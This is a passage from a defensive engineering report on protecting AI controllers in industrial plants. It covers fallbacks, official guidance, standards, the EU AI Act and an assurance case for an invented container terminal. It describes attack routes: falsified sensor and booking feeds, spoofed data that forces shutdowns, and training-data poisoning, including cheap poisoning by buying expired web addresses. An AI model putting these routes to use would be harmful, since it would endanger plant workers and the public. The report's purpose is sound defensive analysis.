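A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no physical path back. A plant can use one to send readings to its office network without letting anyone there send commands back through the same link. Because the receiver cannot acknowledge messages or ask for missing ones, the sender usually repeats them or adds redundant data.

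An AI controller complicates this arrangement because it often needs data from outside. The terminal could send its crane readings out through a diode, but bookings and weather forecasts have to come in. A diode pointing inward would stop information from leaking out by that route, but it would let in false bookings along with genuine ones.

### When the fallback causes harm

Filters and monitors need a fallback action for when they override the learned controller. Stopping was a reasonable fallback for a drone inside a fenced area, but many processes have no action that stays safe for long. Closing the tank's valve prevents an overflow, but if the tank supplies a town, the town will eventually run out of water.

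An attacker may therefore want to trigger the fallback. If someone makes the tank filter's sensor read 1.5 metres too high, the filter blocks filling whenever the true level is above 2.4 metres. The tank never overflows, but it may run short when demand is high. Protecting the sensor prevents this too.

The problem is worse if a suspicious reading from any unprotected feed can trigger a shutdown, because an attacker can then cause one with obviously false data. The false alarm on the Taiwanese railway also exploited a safety procedure. At the terminal, an attacker could keep the planner out of service for as long as they kept sending impossible ship positions.

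A better design responds in stages. If ship positions look wrong, the terminal can replace that feed with the published berth schedule while the AI planner keeps using its other data. If several feeds fail, the planner can work more slowly or hand over some of its tasks. Only protected measurements should be able to trigger a full stop automatically. For other warnings, the monitor can wait for confirmation if the process allows the delay. In the tank example, it can wait only as long as the tank's safety margin permits.

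After a fallback, control also has to return to the learned controller at some point. If the conditions for leaving and re-entering normal operation are the same, a reading close to the threshold can cause rapid switching. To prevent this, the tank's filter could stop filling above 3.9 metres and allow it again only below 3.7. A Simplex system that never returns control automatically also avoids the problem, but one false alarm that triggers the fallback would leave the operator without the learned controller until someone restored it. If the learned controller saves 20% of a site's energy costs, and the site spends a quarter of its time in a fallback that saves nothing, the average saving falls to 15%.

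The fallback needs trustworthy data too, because conventional automation can act on false readings, and running without sensors works only until the predictions drift too far. Manual operation requires staff who can still run the process by hand. Sites that share a signal can fail together. If dozens of generators disconnected whenever their satellite clocks looked wrong, a single spoofed signal could disconnect all those within range, and the sudden loss of power might be more dangerous than the clock error.

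Operators can look for such problems by deliberately switching to the fallback, under supervision and in varied conditions. The conditions need to vary because a trial on a quiet afternoon would show whether the switch works, but not whether the fallback can handle a nearly full tank with a storm approaching and half the data feeds missing.

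## Guidance, standards, law and what operators report

There is plenty of official advice on connecting a learned controller to a plant safely, but most of it is voluntary. Much of the law and many of the standards that bind operators were written for conventional automation.

### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT). Under its four principles, operators should understand AI, consider whether a particular process needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The table of Purdue levels in the first section comes from this guidance.

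One specific recommendation under these broad principles is that the plant should push data out to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. An intruder who takes over the AI platform then has no open path to the machinery.

This arrangement suits a system that forecasts or advises. A controller that moves valves has to send commands back, so CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend setting points at which a person steps in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor. Approving every action of a controller that acts every few minutes would quickly exhaust a person, so operators have to choose these points carefully.

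Operators should also set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional control, for example when the AI system's performance drops too far. Such a threshold may miss a controller that is acting on false data, because the same data can make its performance look good. The threshold therefore needs its own protected measurement, like the tank's safety filter in the previous section.

The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they are unreliable and can fabricate plausible answers. The warning therefore applies even without prompt injection.

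The agencies leave most numbers to the operator. Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and should cut downtime by 25%. False alarms in the example must be "rare", but the agencies don't specify a rate. Leaving the numbers open is understandable in a document meant for dams as well as factories, but two operators could both follow it and end up with very different levels of protection.

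The document says that all actions taken under it are voluntary. It also says that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Guidance on data and networks

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five partner agencies, covers the data used to train AI systems. It recommends that the owner of a dataset sign the original version and that anyone who changes it sign the revision. The data should be kept in a database that only allows additions. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should stop the training and audit the data.

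These measures make it hard to change stored records unnoticed. Two other pieces of advice are less convincing for an AI controller.

The first is a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs as conditions change. The NSA suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a cautious attack, like the one on the mixing plant, can look like ordinary wear. An operator who retrains the controller whenever its inputs drift might train it on the attacker's data.

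The guidance also suggests adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned samples. But in the later tests by Souly and colleagues, extra clean text did not protect language models. Adding clean data may still protect other kinds of model, but an operator shouldn't assume it will.

Poisoning a model trained on public web data can be cheap. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an expired address and change the content there. NSA reports that buying enough of the addresses in one large image dataset to poison it could cost as little as $60. A plant's own archive doesn't have this weakness, but a model the operator downloads might. The agencies recommend asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data, though this would not cover undiscovered poisoning.

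CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) covers the networks that carry live data. Under zero trust, a system doesn't trust a user or device just because it is inside the network, and defenders assume an intruder is already there. The guide, which five US departments and agencies published in April, says that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. It also says that logging is often minimal, which makes attacks harder to investigate.

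The guide prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. Encryption can add delay, and a process often depends more on a reading being genuine than on its being secret. Signing is also less likely to stop the plant when something goes wrong with the keys. If a certificate expires, the readings are still legible, and the plant can keep running as long as the receiver accepts readings whose signatures it can't verify. But accepting them means the feed is no longer protected in this report's sense. An assurance case should cover what happens when a certificate expires.

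Zero trust would have helped in Poland, where a private mobile network let a wind farm communicate with a heating plant. It is less useful against a haulier who is allowed to send bookings but sends false ones.

Many sites would struggle to follow even the basic advice. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, comments on an industry coalition's November report, which makes 18 recommendations. He calls the advice great, but 15 or 20 years late. He says some old systems can't be replaced easily, or even isolated without disrupting the service they support.

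### What safety and security standards assume

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, which covers equipment that has to act correctly to prevent an accident. It grades reliability by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 2 means that a rarely needed function, such as an emergency stop, fails between once in 1,000 and once in 100 times it is needed.

Engineers use such figures to estimate accident rates. If a process needs an emergency stop once in ten years, and the stop fails one time in 500, the expected rate is

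0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 accidents a year,

or one in 5,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the need for a stop doesn't make the stop itself more likely to fail. An attacker who can drive the process into danger and falsify the stop's sensor makes both happen on the same afternoon. The standard does tell designers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but its failure probabilities describe worn-out parts, not opponents.

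Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 handles it differently from hardware. Developers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and test and review that code. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, so no particular line of code fulfils a requirement.

IEC 62443, the main family of standards for industrial security, assumes an attacker. The designer groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level based on the threat it should withstand, from accidental breaches at level 1 to a well-funded team that knows industrial systems at level 4. The International Society of Automation has mapped these standards to zero trust, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*.

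The standard requires systems to validate their inputs and to set outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Both requirements are useful for an AI controller. But input validation will probably accept a false booking from a genuine haulier, because it arrives over an approved connection, in the correct format and with plausible values. Zones also protect only the place where a controller runs, while its behaviour may come from records that another company collected years earlier, outside every zone.

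Designers can't easily combine the two standards either. A security level describes the attacker that a zone should withstand, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so designers have no probability to put into the accident calculation.

### Standards for learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, was an early attempt to connect AI with functional safety. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, the second needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no known methods are sufficient for the third.

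The report also classifies systems by how they use AI. At one extreme, the AI makes decisions inside a safety function. At the other, engineers have separated the AI so that it can't affect safety. The middle group is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by creating more situations where the function has to act. The container terminal's planner belongs in this group.

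Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn these ideas into requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, so few if any products can have a long record under it by December 2026.

NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025 and has been working on another for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile selects and adapts advice from one of NIST's general frameworks for a particular use. Profiles are voluntary and, unlike product standards, don't set criteria a manufacturer's product must meet to pass.

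NIST is also revising its general OT guide. It released the new draft on 21 September 2026, with comments due by 30 November, according to *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The piece argues that buyers should ask for evidence that a product limits who can write to controllers and that it degrades safely, instead of comparing lists of features. For an AI controller, this would mean asking for the result of a test with false inputs.

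### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Ports aren't on this list. A learned safety function built into a crane could instead come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027.

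The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Zhan and colleagues built their data centre controller to save energy, but its failure could overheat servers. If a separate conventional system reliably prevents overheating, the operator can argue that the learned controller isn't a safety component. The Act may therefore reward operators for having a separate safeguard, but also exempt the controller that reads the unprotected feeds from the high-risk duties.

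Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must cope with errors and faults as well as possible, for example with backup or failsafe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must limit the risk that the system's biased outputs feed back into its training.

The article also requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. A false tank-level reading doesn't fit neatly into the last group, because the model may respond to it correctly. But it appears to fall under the article's more general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

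Article 15 doesn't specify how many false sensors a system must withstand or how large an error it may make. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details, and their delays were one reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

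Operators of high-risk systems will also have to arrange human oversight and keep any logs they control for at least six months. In Poland, suspicious activity in one plant's network began about nine months before the attack, so the legal minimum could be too short to reconstruct a similar attack.

### Rules that bind operators in the US and UK

US rules differ by sector. Companies on the main power grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and regulators can fine them if they don't. One of these standards, CIP-012, requires them to protect real-time data from disclosure and modification while it travels between control centres. It doesn't cover the link from a substation's meter to its control centre, where an attacker could falsify a reading before it is sent on to another control centre.

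Since July 2025, port facilities and US-flagged ships have had to meet the US Coast Guard's minimum cybersecurity requirements. They have until July 2027 to appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a security plan. US water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems and certify to the federal government that they have done so, but the law doesn't prescribe particular protections.

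In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, including energy, water and the larger ports, to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach £17 million. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, aimed to extend this regime to data centres and some service providers. Employers also have a general legal duty to protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, including when a neural network controls equipment such as a crane.

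These rules generally treat a learned controller like any other software, so an operator could comply with them without knowing how the controller responds to false position data.

Some evidence suggests that regulation reduces the harm incidents cause. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 330 professionals in which regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded, which could explain part of the difference.

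### An assurance case for the container terminal

An assurance case can help apply general rules to a particular plant. It breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A good case also lists what would invalidate each step, so reviewers know where to look for problems.

For the invented container terminal, the claim might be that the AI planner will not cause a serious accident even if somebody falsifies all four unprotected feeds. Three hazards matter most. A crane could lower a container where there is no truck or where a person is standing. A storm could hit a crane before the crew has tied it down. The planner could stack dangerous goods next to something they react with.

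The planner only requests crane movements. Each crane has a conventional interlock, a kind of safety filter, that allows or blocks them. The case needs protected measurements from two kinds of instrument that the planner doesn't use: a scanner that detects whether a truck is in place and the area is clear, and a wind gauge on each crane.

| Feed | Assumption | Argument and evidence | What would defeat it |
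|---|---|---|---|
| Crane sensors | Correct, and nobody has altered them | Signed messages, calibration records, strict control over who can reprogram the interlocks | A stolen key, a miscalibrated sensor, a changed interlock program |
| Truck positions | May be wrong by any amount | The crane lowers a load only if the scanner finds a truck in place and nobody nearby; tests on every crane | Dirt or heavy rain on the scanner, or staff who override it |
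| Ship positions | May be wrong by any amount | They affect only which berth the cranes serve; a review of every command the planner can send | A crane that moves along its rails while people are working on them |
| Bookings | May be false or invented | False bookings cause delay, and the crane weighs each container itself; tests of the load sensors | Dangerous goods that somebody has declared as harmless |
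| Weather forecast | May be wrong in either direction | The wind gauge triggers the stop; local wind records and timed drills | Wind that rises faster than crews can secure the cranes |

Writing the case down exposes three problems that a general statement about interlocks would hide.

The false truck positions can weaken the protection without making the interlock less reliable, because the terminal has to depend on it more often. Suppose the scanner wrongly reports a truck in one out of 10,000 cases where there is none. If the planner normally requests a lowering where there is no truck once a month, the scanner will allow one about every 830 years. If false positions cause ten such requests a day, about 300 times as many, it will allow one about every 2.7 years.

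A simple remedy is to suspend the planner after three blocked requests until somebody has found the cause. If an attacker triggers this suspension once a month, the attacks add 36 requests a year to the normal 12, and the expected interval between failures is about 210 years. The remedy also gives the attacker an easy way to stop the planner.

The wind gauge measures only the present wind, but tying down a crane takes time. Suppose this takes 30 minutes, the crane must be secure before the wind reaches 25 metres per second, and the wind rises by at most 0.2 metres per second each minute. The wind can then rise by 6 metres per second while the crew is working, so they have to start when it reaches 19 metres per second. They may start earlier because of a forecast but must never start later because of one. A false forecast of calm weather then does no harm, although a false storm warning still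 wastes working time.

There is no comparable solution for dangerous goods. The sensors cannot detect what is inside a sealed container, so the terminal relies on documents. It could compare the booking with a declaration from the shipping line, but both might repeat the same false statement by the sender. Unless the terminal has an independent check, such as inspections, the claim should explicitly exclude this hazard.

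An engineer from outside the planner's development team should test whether the planner has any path to the crane motors that bypasses the interlock, and repeat the test after each network change. In the Triton attack, intruders targeted the safety controllers themselves, so the test should also cover the interlock's program.

### AMLAS and the learned part

The interlocks carry most of the safety argument, but the planner still has to behave well enough not to overload them. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers build an assurance case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

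1. Define what the component does and which hazards of the wider system it can contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements that developers can test on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers didn't use for training.
6. Integrate it into the real system and test it there.

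Every stage produces evidence and a written piece of the argument. At the terminal, the second stage might require that the planner instructs a crane to lower a container when no truck is there in fewer than one in 10,000 lifts, including on days when a feed is missing. The third stage would then have to produce evidence that the data contain enough days with a missing feed. If the terminal retrains the planner, it has to repeat the later stages, and the earlier ones too if the planner's task has changed.

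Under AMLAS, developers check whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These checks suit data that nobody has tampered with, but a skilled attacker can produce records that seem to pass all four. The terminal would therefore have to add an argument about who could have changed the records. However carefully a developer follows AMLAS, unprotected records can't be used to certify a hard limit, as Shinohara and colleagues proved for linear plants. This is another reason to put the hard limits in the interlocks.

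The method also needs a person who can judge when the evidence is enough, because it structures the argument but sets no score at which a planner counts as safe. An assurance case can look well organized even when its evidence is weak.

### AI use in operational technology

A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, gives a rough idea of how many operators face these questions. Of the organisations surveyed, 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

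Respondents didn't know whether another 26% of the systems could write back. The AI platform, the cloud and the control equipment may come from three different companies, and according to the survey report, none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. An operator in this position couldn't list the commands that the planner can send, which is the first step of the terminal's assurance case.

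In his survey, Michael Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller. These should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change, flag unusual values, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. The checks resemble the safety filters described in the previous section. But because they test only the command, they may pass one that looks normal but is dangerous in the plant's actual state.

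The security company OPSWAT helped present the results (SANS Institute, 2026), and Help Net Security's article doesn't give the number of respondents. The 37% also combines pilots with full deployments, and process control with less direct uses, so it isn't the share of plants that a learned controller runs.

Other surveys suggest that extensive use is still uncommon. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders and found that only 19% used AI in four or more operational areas, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). Those areas include predictive maintenance, so the figure is weak evidence of how many use AI for control. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey about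 AI for cybersecurity, despite its broad title. Nozomi sponsored the survey with BlastWave, another security vendor.

### Logs and incidents

An operator needs records to find out whether false data misled a controller. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated began because someone suspected that something was wrong. In most cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

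Dragos sells monitoring, and the companies that call it for help aren't a random sample. But investigators in Poland also lacked complete logs. Investigating an attack on an AI controller would require even more detailed records.

In the SANS Institute's main 2026 survey of industrial security, 34% of respondents had experienced an incident in the past 12 months. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the previous year's figure as 22%, which would be an increase of about 1.5 times. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) puts the increase at 1.7 times. Both articles report a clear increase, although part of it may reflect who answered each year.

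### Running the plant by hand

The same survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz reports that 15% said they could fully, 34% said they could partially, and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% presumably thought they couldn't.

With a random sample of this size, the 15% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The 40% who answered "don't know" add more uncertainty. The true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of them worked at a site that could manage, to 55%, if all of them did. In an assurance case, "don't know" counts as no, because a terminal can't claim manual operation as its fallback if nobody has tried it.

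The survey also has commercial sponsors, including the security company Claroty, which discloses its sponsorship in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. It's hard to see how the sponsors would benefit from this particular answer. Respondents to a security survey probably pay more attention to security than average, which would make the real share lower.

Security leaders were far more confident. All those surveyed said their plants would keep running through a complete compromise of office IT, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is a little unfair, because the leaders weren't asked about running for more than 48 hours without central control, and there were fewer of them. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests, so the basis for their confidence is unclear.

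In an earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for reduced or manual operation. This does not show that preparedness used to be better, because the question was different. A site that has rehearsed its plan for an afternoon may still be unable to work that way for two days.

Staffing may be the tightest constraint. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe operational risk. CISA and its partners expect heavy reliance on AI to erode manual skills further. Yet only 58% of the incident exercises that security leaders described require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to attend, while 83% require the office IT security team. At the terminal, the exercise should include the crane drivers and the dispatchers who would have to assign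 trucks by radio, and it should last longer than one shift.
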